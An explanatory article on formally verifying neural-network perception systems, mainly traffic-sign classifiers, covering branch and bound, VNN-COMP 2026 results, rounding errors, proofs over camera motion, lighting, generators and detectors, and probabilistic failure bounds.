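- margin of stop over "no entry": 1.5 − a

For the unaltered image, a and b are both zero and the network reports "stop". Can any permitted change make it report "go straight"?

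The simplest way to find out is to track the range of each quantity separately. Both u + v and u − v lie between −2 and 2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2. The margin over "go straight" is then at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The margin might still never be negative, because this calculation allows a and b to be 2 at the same time, which would need v to be both 1 and −1.

Bounding each neuron's output with a straight line keeps some of the connection between the neurons. On the range from −2 to 2, max(0, z) is never greater than (z + 2)/2, and the two are equal at both ends. So a is at most (u + v + 2)/2 and b is at most (u − v + 2)/2. When we add these bounds, v cancels out, and the sum is at most u + 2, which is at most 3. The margin is therefore at least −0.5, which is a better bound but still does not decide the question.

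The remaining error comes from not knowing whether each neuron is in its zero part or its rising part. Branch and bound treats these as separate cases, starting with neuron 1. If u + v is negative or zero, a is zero and b is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this case is finished. If u + v is positive, a equals u + v exactly, but the straight-line limit for b still allows a margin as low as −0.5. The verifier then splits this case by the sign of u − v.

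| Case | a | b | Smallest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| u + v ≤ 0 | 0 | at most 2 | 0.5 |
| u + v > 0 and u − v ≤ 0 | u + v | 0 | 0.5 |
| u + v > 0 and u − v > 0 | u + v | u − v | 0.5 |

The three cases cover every permitted change, and the margin is at least 0.5 in each. This proves that the network never outputs "go straight" within these pixel limits, even though u and v can take infinitely many values.

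The method is sound, meaning it never declares an unsafe decision safe, because each limit is at or below the true minimum. For ReLU networks it is also complete, meaning enough splitting settles every case. But each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 100 undecided neurons could produce 2^100 cases. The method is therefore practical only if it can close most branches early.

The winner of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2026, α,β-CROWN, works this way. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), it adjusts its straight-line limits by gradient ascent to make them as tight as possible, uses the information gained from each split, and bounds many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. Several competing tools first run a quick search for counterexamples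 and attempt a proof only if it fails, since there is no point in trying to prove something false. (Splitting can also bound the probability of a failure instead of ruling it out, which is a separate calculation.)

### Checking only the danger list

The same two-neuron network fails the older requirement that the class never change. If u and v are both 1, then a is 2, the margin over "no entry" is −0.5, and the network reports "no entry". A verifier checking this requirement would return this image as a counterexample and stop.

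If the danger list contains only "go straight", the verifier doesn't have to check the margin of "stop" over "no entry". In a network with 43 classes, it would compare "stop" only with the classes on the list. This saves work, and the verifier can prove a case that it would refute if it checked every class.

In the glare example, comparing "go straight" only with "stop" wrongly rejected the classifier with the lens hood fitted. A verifier can avoid this error by splitting the range of glare, from 0 to 9, at 7. Below 7, "stop" scores at least 2.3 higher than "go straight", and from 7 to 9, "no entry" scores at least 0.8 higher. Since a harmless class always scores higher than "go straight", the classifier never outputs "go straight".

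The competition's file format can already express the exact condition. Each file lists alternative conditions that would make an input a counterexample, and each alternative combines several inequalities. For the usual requirement, the alternatives cover all other classes. For a danger list, the file would have one alternative per dangerous class, stating that its score is at least as high as every other score. A manufacturer who wanted this check could use an existing verifier and would only need to write a different file.

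### The traffic-sign benchmark

The competition has included traffic signs since 2023, when Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara proposed a benchmark based on GTSRB. Its three networks are binarised, meaning each weight in their main layers is −1 or 1. Such networks need little memory and energy, so they would suit a small computer in a car.

Networks whose neurons output −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones are awkward to verify. If a neuron's possible inputs extend even slightly to both sides of zero, its output could be either value, which abruptly widens the bounds for the next layer. A search for counterexamples also has no slope to follow, because the output is constant on either side of zero.

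The networks take images of 64, 48 and 30 pixels square, and classify 96.5%, 95.3% and 81.5% of test images of German traffic signs correctly. For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan drew three test images at random and set five limits on how much any pixel value may change: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, where pixel values normally run from 0 to 255. A tool has at most eight minutes for each of the resulting 45 cases, which adds up to six hours.

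Every picture within a limit of 5 is also within a limit of 10, so a proof at 10 also holds at 5, and a counterexample at 5 is also one at 10. Together, the five cases for one image therefore show the limit at which the decision stops being safe.

The benchmark follows the older definition and forbids all class changes. If the network classifies the original sign correctly, a proof therefore also shows that it will not mistake any input in the set for a dangerous class, whichever classes are on the danger list. A counterexample shows a dangerous mistake only if the new class is on the list. Running the network on the counterexample reveals that class, but if it is harmless, a dangerous counterexample may still exist elsewhere in the set, because the tool stops at the first one it finds. Even proofs for all 45 cases would cover at most nine of the 12,630 test images in GTSRB.

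In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of the 3,373 cases, found counterexamples for 1,182, and left about 6% open. The sign cases make up little more than 1% of the total, so the 6% figure is a poor guide to them. Its results on three other benchmarks show that how much a verifier can settle varies greatly with the kind of network.

| Benchmark | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Open |
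|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, networks trained to be provable, mostly hard cases | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each. When researchers first verified them, some cases took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases with about two minutes for each case. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs and far more neurons, and many cases remain open even for 32 by 32 photographs. The shares of open cases in the last two rows overstate the difficulty of a typical image, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes cases that a simple method could prove and the third benchmark includes many slow ones by design.

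### What rounding does to a proof

The calculation for the two-neuron network used exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit arithmetic common on graphics processors, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, so two programs that add them in different orders can produce slightly different scores.

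This affects proofs in two ways. The verifier's limits may be slightly wrong, so a margin it calculates as 0.00001 could actually be negative. And even a flawless proof about the mathematical network does not exactly describe the program in the car, which does its own rounding. These problems matter little when the proved margin is 0.5, but they do matter when it is close to zero, as it will be in a search for the largest safe pixel limit.

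Counterexamples have the same problem, but anyone can check them by running the network. The competition changed how it checks them in 2026. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem being solved. If the pixel limit is 5, one tool can correctly prove that no counterexample exists while another correctly finds one at 5.00001, and the judges would have to accept both.

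Under the new rule, the altered image must respect the limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the resulting scores satisfy the conditions for a counterexample exactly, it counts as correct and overrules any claimed proof. If they miss by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overrule a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the standard program rounds too, so the rule makes verdicts on borderline cases repeatable but does not guarantee that they are true.

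A claimed proof is harder to check. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. They discourage such errors by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and giving 10 for a correct one. They also include a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, and another with 100 artificial problems whose answers are known.

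SobolBox, one of the 2026 entries, shows why the penalty is needed. It samples the region, looks for the extreme scores and reports the property as proved if those it finds are acceptable. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of 21 cases, the judges accepted 19 of its answers and rejected two, which left it with a negative score.

The leading tools did much better. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, whose developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. These counts include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. For use in a vehicle, a low error count in a competition is weaker evidence than a proof that a second, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such checkable proofs as a long-term goal. In the meantime, an engineer can reduce the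 risk by using a tool that accounts for its own rounding errors, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor, or by accepting a proof only if the margin is well above any plausible rounding error.

### Whether pixel limits describe glare

All the sign results above concern small changes to pixel values or to values inside the network, so they don't cover strong glare, as explained earlier, or most camera movements. If the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, the values along every edge can change by as much as 200, although a person would notice no difference.

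Raising the perturbation limit does not help. With a limit of 128, a plain mid-grey picture is in the perturbation set of every possible image, because no pixel value from 0 to 255 is more than 128 away from the middle. The grey picture would then be in the sets of both the stop sign and the 80 speed-limit sign, and no classifier could give it both labels.

Pixel limits are also too loose because they let each value vary independently, so the set includes fine noise patterns that no lens or weather would produce. If a counterexample is one of these patterns, the decision is unsafe by the definition, but the failure may never happen on a road unless somebody causes it.

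Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured. The one-pixel changes to the traffic lights are tiny when measured by the number of pixels altered but enormous when measured by the largest change to any value, so a proof that limits the change in each value to 15 would generally not exclude them. Wicker and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to choose a single measure.

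They also offer some evidence that pixel changes are more than a curiosity. They altered a few pixels in a photograph of a traffic light in Oxford so that YOLO, a widely used object detector, misread it. When they printed the altered picture and photographed the print from several angles and distances, YOLO still misread it, mostly as an oven or a microwave. Such a failure can therefore survive a change of viewpoint. But someone had searched for those pixels, and it doesn't follow that dirt or low sun would produce a similar combination.

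The objection is therefore right about what the existing results cover. A proof for a limit of 5 rules out failures from weak sensor noise and overall brightness changes of up to 5, in any combination, which random testing could not do. It provides no assurance about strong glare. Huang and colleagues defined manipulations with changes of camera angle, scratches and weather in mind, but their experiments on signs added and subtracted fixed amounts.

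Bound propagation avoids this objection because it only needs a description of the perturbation set that it can calculate with. In the glare example, that description was a single number from 0 to 10. If a formula turns that number into pixel values, a verifier can treat the formula as extra layers in front of the network and bound the whole chain, even where individual pixels change by 200. Whether the result holds for real glare depends on how well the formula describes it. The competition has a benchmark that puts a trained image generator in front of a classifier in this way, and another that derives its pixel limits from small camera movements.

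## Proofs over camera angle, lighting and wear

A passing cloud darkens a whole stop sign at once, and turning the camera moves every edge in the picture together. If a formula describes such a change, the perturbation set P(x) contains one picture for each setting of a few numbers, called parameters.

### Brightness and contrast

Two parameters are enough for simple changes of lighting. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, use this formula for every pixel:

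new value = μ × old value + ν

Here μ changes the contrast, and ν makes the whole picture lighter or darker. The original pixel values are fixed, so each new value is linear in μ and ν, and a verifier can encode the formula exactly. It can also include the sensor's upper limit of 255, because max(0, z) − max(0, z − 255) equals z between 0 and 255 and equals 255 above that, and both terms are ReLU functions.

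The set of pictures that a change in brightness can produce is much smaller than a pixel box that contains it. Suppose a digit on a speed limit sign has the value 130 on a background of 100, and every pixel may brighten by the same amount, up to 30. The digit is then always 30 lighter than the background. The smallest box that contains all these pictures lets each pixel rise by 0 to 30 independently, so it also includes a picture in which only the background rises, to 130, and the digit vanishes. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the box has 3,072 dimensions, and the brightened pictures form a single line through it. A proof for the box can therefore fail even if the classifier is safe for every brightened picture.

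In an example from Kouvaros and Lomuscio, brightening a handwritten digit changed at least one pixel by 17.16, while random noise that made its class less clear changed no pixel by more than 16.02. Any limit on pixel change that allows the brightened digit therefore also allows the noisy one.

They tested a small network that read 93% of handwritten digits correctly, using 100 digits that it got right. For the narrowest range of brightness and contrast, their program settled all 100 cases in about a second each and proved only two safe. Because the formula is exact, each of the other 98 digits has a setting of μ and ν at which another class scores at least as high. The network is very fragile, so this result is little evidence about better ones, but it shows that a verifier can settle such questions quickly. Shifts in the digit's position were harder to check. When the digit could move by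 up to one pixel in each direction, the program settled only five cases within 200 seconds each, and none was safe.

### Blur

A blurred pixel is a weighted average of the original pixel and its neighbours. The table of weights is called a kernel, and it can depend on a parameter. For example, a sideways blur of strength s, from 0 to 1, can give each pixel a weight of 1 − 2s/3 and its left and right neighbours s/3 each. A bright stroke one pixel wide has the value 200 on a background of 50.

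| Blur strength s | Pixel left of the stroke | Stroke | Pixel right of the stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The stroke has the value 200 − 100s and its neighbours have 50 + 50s, so at full strength the stroke becomes a grey band three pixels wide. These values are linear in s, so a verifier can again use them without approximation.

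Blur from a real lens is harder to handle because the kernel itself grows wider. Defocus has one parameter, the kernel's radius, while motion blur has two, length and direction. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel, gives a pixel at distance d a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the blur, so each pixel value follows a curve as σ varies. An image that loses both contrast and sharpness is also difficult because it contains products such as s × μ. A verifier that works with straight lines must first enclose each curve between them, and the same problem arises when the camera moves.

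### A stop sign seen from an uncertain position

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a roadside stop sign and a camera whose position and direction are not known exactly. Kouvaros and Lomuscio are co-authors, and Durand and Gariel work for Joby Aviation, an aircraft maker.

A traffic sign is flat, which makes the geometry manageable. If a camera photographs a flat surface from two places, a fixed rule links each point in one picture to the point in the other that shows the same spot. This rule is a homography, and a table of nine numbers describes it:

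H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

K contains the camera's focal length and the centre of its image. R describes how the camera has turned, and t describes how it has moved. The surface faces direction n and is a distance d from the first camera position. The perturbation thus has at most six parameters, three for turning and three for movement, however many pixels the picture has.

If the camera only turns, t is zero and the formula reduces to K R K⁻¹. This no longer depends on the surface's direction or distance, so it holds for scenes of any shape, as Durand and colleagues point out. The sign needs to be flat only when the camera changes position.

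To compute the new picture, a program takes each pixel and works out which point of the original picture it now shows. Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a movement called yaw. The study's formula for the column can be simplified to

u₀ = f × tan(ψ + arctan(u / f))

where u is the pixel's distance to the right of the image centre, u₀ is that of the matching point in the original picture, and f is the focal length in pixels. In other words, a pixel that looked in one direction now looks ψ further round.

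When a camera with a focal length of 100 pixels turns by 5 degrees, the central pixel shows what was previously 8.7 columns to its right. A pixel 20 columns right of the centre shows what was 9.3 columns to its right. The row changes slightly as well. Shifting the whole picture by a fixed amount cannot reproduce this perspective effect, because the pixels shift by different amounts.

The matching point usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four nearest values. Durand and colleagues follow one pixel of a traffic sign as the yaw increases from 0 to 10 degrees. Its value starts near black, rises to white and then drops to grey as different parts of the sign pass through the pixel.

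### Making the straight lines safe

The verifier needs a lower and an upper limit for this curve, each made of straight pieces. Durand and colleagues build on an algorithm that Batten and colleagues published in 2024 for rotations and other changes within the image plane. For the lower limit, the program divides the range of angles, samples the pixel's value in each part and fits a line just below the samples. But the curve may dip below the line between samples. A proof based on that line would be invalid, because it could miss pictures that belong to the set.

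The program therefore calculates the most that the line could rise above the curve and lowers the line by that amount. This requires a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between them (the line's height minus the curve's) can change. On an interval of angles, the gap is at most the average of its values at the two ends plus half the constant times the width of the interval.

For example, suppose black is 0 and white is 1, and the line exceeds the curve by 0 at one end of a 0.2-degree interval and by 0.01 at the other. If the gap changes by at most 0.3 per degree, the excess inside the interval could be as large as 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.035. Suppose the program accepts a possible excess of up to 0.01 more than the largest it has sampled. That threshold is 0.02 here, so the program has to split the interval. If the pieces are 0.05 degrees wide and no sampled excess is above 0.01, the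 excess can be at most 0.01 + 0.0075 = 0.0175. The program then lowers the line by 0.02, which puts it below the curve at every angle in the interval, including those it never sampled.

The guarantee depends on this constant, as it does in the search methods that step through a region, but here the constant describes only the picture, and the program can calculate it. Geometry determines how fast the matching point moves, and the picture determines how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. For yaw, the point moves sideways fastest at one end of the range or at one other angle, for which the study gives a formula. The calculation fails only if a pixel's line of sight turns to a right angle with the camera's original direction, which would take a turn of at least 72 degrees in the pictures tested.

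These lines go to a verifier called VENUS, which propagates bounds through the network. Durand and colleagues had to change VENUS to use the lines instead of one fixed range per pixel. All the lines refer to the same angle, so if one pixel's limits assume a yaw of 2 degrees, all the others do too. This excludes many of the impossible pictures in the pixel box.

They compared their program with the 2024 algorithm on rotations within the image plane, since the older one cannot handle perspective.

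| Range and pictures | Time per picture, 2024 algorithm | Time per picture, new program | Reduction in the area between the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°, handwritten digits | 88 s | 7 s | 0.6% |
| 5°, small colour photographs | 910 s | 99 s | 1.0% |
| 20°, handwritten digits | 90 s | 36 s | 5.6% |
| 20°, small colour photographs | 891 s | 531 s | 7.3% |

The new program mainly improves speed, partly by handling pixels in parallel, and its limits are only slightly tighter. It still needs over a minute and a half to prepare the limits for one 32-by-32-pixel photograph, before work on the network begins.

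### How many decisions the proofs cover

The researchers then tried to prove that networks from the verification competition give the same answers when the camera moves, using 100 pictures from each of three collections. In the table, roll rotates the camera around its line of sight, pitch tilts it up or down, and yaw turns it left or right.

| Camera change | Digits proved safe | Photographs proved safe | Traffic signs proved safe |
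|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The zeros for traffic signs are alarming, but they are lower bounds, and the true share of safe decisions may be higher. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the sign cases. In the others, it found a picture within the limits that changed the class, but the limits include some pictures that no camera position would produce. Durand and colleagues attribute the zeros mainly to the networks, which also do badly against simple pixel changes.

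The results also depend on how the test fills the edges of the picture. When the camera turns, part of the new picture lies outside the old one. The program filled that part with black, whereas a real camera would capture more of the street. For the colour photographs and a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, the verifier proved 34% of decisions safe with black edges and 42% with edges that mirrored the picture. For the traffic signs, mirrored edges made no difference.

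The angles and distances also match real camera movements less closely than they appear to. Handwritten digits have no camera position, and the researchers estimated a focal length for each collection that gave reasonable-looking changes. Their simplified formulas for movement assume that the surface lies flat in front of the camera, like a road marking, so a sideways step shears the picture. If the surface were an upright sign facing the camera, the same step would shift the picture instead. The results for turning are therefore more relevant to traffic signs than those for movement, because the effect of turning doesn't depend on where the surface is.

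For the digits, the share proved safe against yaw fell as the range widened, from 76% at 1 degree to 57% at 3 degrees, 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. Some of the drop is real, because larger turns are harder for the network, and some arises because the straight lines used in the proof fit a longer curve less well. Splitting the range into smaller intervals would improve the fit but take more computation.

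The study's last test used a network that detects whether a runway is visible in a picture from an approaching aircraft, which would help the pilot decide whether to continue the landing. The network had not been trained to withstand camera movement. The researchers could prove only 16% of its decisions safe for movements of 10 cm and 1% for turns of 1 degree. An aircraft flying at 60 metres per second covers 10 cm in under two milliseconds, so a proof for that distance covers a very short part of an approach. The test counted both missing a visible runway and reporting one that isn't visible as errors. If only the second is dangerous, a check with a danger list would leave out the pictures in which the runway is visible, and the proved share could be different.

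All these proofs assume that the camera has been calibrated to remove lens distortion, and that nothing blocks its view of the surface as the viewpoint changes. Calibration is routine, but the second condition is harder to meet on a road, where a lamp post or a branch can cover half a stop sign after the car moves a metre.

A camera proof can cover very small movements, as in MetaRoom, one of the competition's benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois proposed it for image classifiers with about 0.5 to 7.4 million weights. Its cases allow the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or to turn by about 0.00025 degrees. In a camera that spreads a 50-degree view over 1,000 pixels, that turn moves the picture by one two-hundredth of a pixel. The vibration of a moving car is far larger. Such proofs would be useful on a road only if a very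 large number of them together covered the movements that really occur.

### Covering every position of a sensor

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) starts with a description of the scene and a rule for what the sensor would record, instead of a photograph. The description includes details such as the sensor's distance from a sign, its viewing angle and the sign's shape. The paper's program, Tiler, divides the possible positions into small adjoining tiles. For each tile, it calculates the range of every sensor reading and uses a verifier to check whether the network gives the right answer throughout.

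Verification then needs no new starting image as a car approaches a stop sign, because another tile already covers the shorter distance. The scene description also states which sign is there, so Tiler checks the network's answer against the true class. It could just as well check the answer against the danger list for that class.

Yang and Rinard's sign example uses a simulated LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. It sends a 32 by 32 grid of beams towards a square, triangular or round sign. The sensor can be 30 to 60 units away and up to 45 degrees to either side. They tested an ordinary network and a binarised one on classifying the sign's shape.

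| Network | Tiles per shape | Positions proved correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,400 | 96.9% | 4.8 hours |
| Ordinary | 21,600 | 98.6% | 9.9 hours |
| Binarised | 5,400 | 96.3% | 35 seconds |
| Binarised | 21,600 | 98.3% | 3 minutes |

Yang and Rinard proved the ordinary network correct at every position for triangular signs. The binarised network was hundreds of times faster to check, which is surprising because bound propagation is awkward to apply to such networks. For that network they used a different kind of solver, designed for variables with only two possible values. They also saved time on the ordinary network by starting with large tiles and dividing only those the verifier couldn't decide. This gave the same 98.6% in 2.1 hours.

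In some tiles of the remaining 1.4%, the verifier found readings that changed the answer but did not look like the true shape, because the calculated ranges include combinations that no position produces. Using smaller tiles removes some of these combinations. In other tiles, the readings did resemble the true shape and the network misclassified them, so an engineer can look there for real failures.

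Sensor noise makes the guarantee slightly weaker. The simulated noise has a bell-shaped distribution, so no finite range contains every possible reading. Yang and Rinard extended each range by five standard deviations in both directions, so the probability that all 1,024 readings fall within their ranges is above 99.9%. The proof does not cover cases where any reading falls outside its range. This exception would be unnecessary for a sensor with a known maximum error.

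Another experiment measured how much the bounds exaggerate, using a network that estimates a camera's position on a simulated road. The road is 100 units wide, and the camera can be up to 40 units from the centre line. The proof, across 960,000 tiles, showed that the estimate of the sideways position is never wrong by more than 12.66 units. Ordinary sampling found an error of 9.12 units, so the true worst case lies between the two. For 99% of positions, the proved limit was 2.65 units. A map of the limits for each tile is therefore more informative than a single worst-case figure, which can make a network that is accurate almost everywhere look poor.

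During operation, the car or aircraft can check whether a new image fits into any of the tiles. If it doesn't, the proof does not apply and the system can issue a warning. On 500 ordinary pictures from the simulated road, this check raised no alarm. It flagged all 500 pictures with added noise and all 500 from a road with different markings. The check took 0.04 seconds per picture when it used the network's own answer to guide the search.

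The main obstacle is the number of tiles. Adding the sensor's height and the sun's elevation to the sign example, with 50 steps for each, would multiply the number of tiles by 2,500, and the check would take about 500 days at the speed given in the table's first row. Yang and Rinard therefore recommend the method for scenes that a few numbers can describe. Their own scenes are also idealised, with one clean sign on open ground, so the proofs hold for a real sensor only as far as its readings match the simulated ones.

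### Glare, dirt and faded paint

Some effects of glare and wear have simple formulas. Light that scatters evenly in the lens mixes each pixel with white, and a single parameter can set the share of white. Fading can move each colour towards white or grey at its own rate. A 5-by-5-pixel patch of mud can be in 784 places on a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a program can check them all.

Proofs with these formulas would be useful, but they would cover only crude simplifications of real conditions. Glare depends on the position of the sun, scratches on the windscreen, reflections inside the lens and the surface of the sign. Paint fades unevenly. A formula that lets dirt cover any combination of the 1,024 pixels allows 2^1024 patterns, most of which look like random speckle, so the set has the same fault as a pixel box. A formula that allows only square patches leaves out streaks, splashes and snow.

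### Proofs through a trained image generator

Researchers can train a second network to imitate the imperfection instead of writing a formula for it. This network, the generator, takes a clean picture and a few control numbers and produces an altered picture. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network, with the control numbers as its input.

One benchmark in the verification competition works this way with handwritten digits. The generator takes a digit and a description of the change, and produces a slanted version. The joined network has 792 inputs, which leaves eight control numbers besides the digit's 784 pixels. Tools must prove that the classifier reads the digit correctly for every setting of the control numbers within a range around a typical change. Ladner and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that tools attempted in 2026. Slanting has a simple formula,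 so the benchmark is more a test of the method than a solution to a hard case.

Other benchmarks involve vehicles and aircraft. In one, a generator network produces camera pictures of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. In another, a generator supplies images to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for changes in the environment. With only four or five inputs, these tasks cover much more visual variety than a formula for brightness would, but the generators are complicated to bound.

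A proof of this kind covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. A generator that learned glare from photographs taken through clean windscreens may never produce the star-shaped streaks that a scratched windscreen adds, however the verifier sets its control numbers. A classifier that misclassifies pictures with those streaks as "go straight" would still pass, even with correct mathematics, because the perturbation set would not include those pictures.

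The generator can also produce pictures it should not. For some control numbers, the sign may be illegible or resemble a different sign. A counterexample based on such a picture would be stronger evidence of a flaw in the generator than of one in the classifier. People can inspect and discard such a counterexample, but they have no comparable way to notice a picture that the generator failed to produce.

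One can test for missing pictures by taking photographs of real glare that were not used in training and finding the control numbers that reproduce each one most closely. If the closest match is always within some small pixel distance, the verifier can add a pixel box of that size around every generated picture. The proof would then cover the tested photographs, but its coverage of new ones would have to be estimated statistically. A larger box also makes the proof harder. Kouvaros and Lomuscio already add a pixel box after their shifts and changes of scale, to allow for the blending of neighbouring pixels.

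### Proofs that rely on a trained detector

A trained network can also describe the condition without producing pictures. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* applies this idea to a network from the carmaker Audi that calculates where a car should go next from pictures of the road. The researchers wanted to show that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. No formula on pixels defines "the road bends to the right", so they trained a detector on labelled pictures to recognise it.

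The detector reads the values that the Audi network computes in a layer near its output, rather than the picture itself. The verifier therefore ignores all the earlier layers and checks whether any combination of values in that late layer can make the detector report a right-hand bend while the output steers far left. If none can, the network will not steer far left for any picture that the detector recognises as a right-hand bend. The same method could check whether a sign with glare can lead to "go straight", since the forbidden output can be any set of linear conditions on the scores.

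The proof was too difficult when neurons could take any combination of values. The researchers therefore limited it to the range of values recorded for the training pictures, which came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. They also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons' values, because separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose. The proof then depends on a monitor in the car. If a neuron's value stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 in training and reaches 0.8 on the road, the monitor has to warn that the proof does not apply.

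The paper sets out a detector's mistakes in a table with four cases. The same table for a glare detector is below, with invented numbers given as shares of all pictures.

| | Glare on the sign | No glare on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports glare | α = 18% | β = 5% |
| Detector reports no glare | γ = 2% | 75% |

The proof covers the pictures in β unnecessarily, which can make it harder to complete but does not weaken the guarantee. It leaves out the pictures in γ even though they have glare, so the researchers claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, which is 98% here. They also require the network to behave safely on any training pictures that the detector missed.

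The 98% figure overstates how well the proof covers glare, because it counts all pictures, including the 80% with no glare. The detector misses 2 in 20 of those with glare, so the proof leaves out 10% of the pictures it was meant to cover. On an evening when every sign is in glare, the proof would leave out 10% of all pictures, even if the detector worked as well as before. Someone also has to estimate γ from labelled pictures, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the sample. Missed pictures are not necessarily dangerous, but the proof does not establish how many are.

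Under these conditions, the researchers proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight there, and they suspected that the network itself was the reason. Some detectors failed, including one for vehicles in neighbouring lanes, which did little better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that a network discards information its output doesn't need, so its late layers no longer show whether those vehicles are there.

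This could be a serious problem for glare and dirt. A good sign classifier should produce nearly the same values in its late layers for a clean stop sign and a dirty one, so a detector that reads those values would have little information about the dirt. Reading an earlier layer would give the detector more information, but the verifier would have to analyse more of the network.

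## Calculated bounds on the failure probability

A worst-case verifier marks a decision as unsafe as soon as it finds one counterexample. In the glare example, the classifier fails requirement 2 because of the levels between 9.8 and 10, and it would also fail if it output "go straight" at every level above 1. Anyone choosing between two such classifiers, or deciding whether to fit a lens hood, needs to know how much of the perturbation set causes errors. This is one reason some researchers replace "never" with "with probability at most δ", which is requirement 3.

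### Never, or hardly ever

The failing part can be extremely small when many values vary at once. Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32-by-32-pixel image of a stop sign has its own random noise, anywhere between −1 and 1 grey levels, and the margin of "stop" over "go straight" is

1 − 0.001 × (sum of all the noise values)

The margin is negative only if the sum exceeds 1,000. The largest possible sum is 3,072, so requirement 2 fails. But positive and negative noise mostly cancel out, and the sum is typically around 32 above or below zero. Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of a sum above 1,000 at less than 1 in 10^70, so nobody would ever see this failure happen by chance. *PROVEN* argues more generally that worst-case analysis can be too conservative when something is known about the noise, as with random errors from rounding, image preprocessing and background noise.

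The calculated probability of less than 1 in 10^70 does not apply when an attacker chooses the changes to the input. Someone who knows the network's weights can raise every value by one grey level and reach the sum of 3,072 at the first attempt. The calculation also fails without an attacker if the noise values are not independent. For example, a cloud moving off the sun can slightly brighten the image, which moves all the values in the same direction. An increase of a third of a grey level in each value brings the sum to 1,024, which could cause the failure.

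Requirement 2 is therefore the right one for changes an attacker could make. An engineer can also use both requirements, for example by proving that no glare up to 9 leads to a dangerous reading and then bounding the probability only for levels above 9.

### Halving the range of glare

The program calculates a lower and an upper limit that are certain to enclose the failure probability. If the upper limit is at or below δ, requirement 3 holds. If the lower limit is above δ, requirement 3 fails. If δ lies between the limits, the program has to bring them closer together.

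The earlier proof showed that glare from 0 to 9 never leads to "go straight". If all levels from 0 to 10 are equally likely, the failure probability is at most 10%, the share of levels between 9 and 10. A program can halve this undecided interval and run a verifier on each half. From 9 to 9.5, "no entry" still scores at least 0.3 more than "go straight", so this half is safe and the failure probability is at most 5%. The half from 9.5 to 10 contains both safe and dangerous levels, so the program halves it again.

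| Undecided interval halved at | New proof | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 9 to 9.5 is safe | 0 to 5% |
| 9.75 | 9.5 to 9.75 is safe | 0 to 2.5% |
| 9.875 | 9.875 to 10 is dangerous | 1.25% to 2.5% |
| 9.8125 | 9.8125 to 9.875 is dangerous | 1.875% to 2.5% |
| 9.78125 | 9.75 to 9.78125 is safe | 1.875% to 2.1875% |

To prove an interval dangerous, the verifier has to show that "go straight" has the highest score at every level in it. One counterexample is not enough, because a single level has probability zero.

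After three halvings, we know that the classifier's failure probability is more than 1% and at most 3%. The true value is 2%. The calculated bounds approach this value but never reach it, so a program checking whether the probability is at most 2% would run forever.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents PV, a fast version of this procedure built on ordinary bound propagation. PV works on the pieces with the highest probability first, since settling those narrows the range most. Its bounds are valid at every stage, so a user can stop it once they are tight enough. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound, and that it is complete except in borderline cases like the limit of exactly 2%. The completeness proof does not cover the rule that worked best in their tests for choosing which input to halve.

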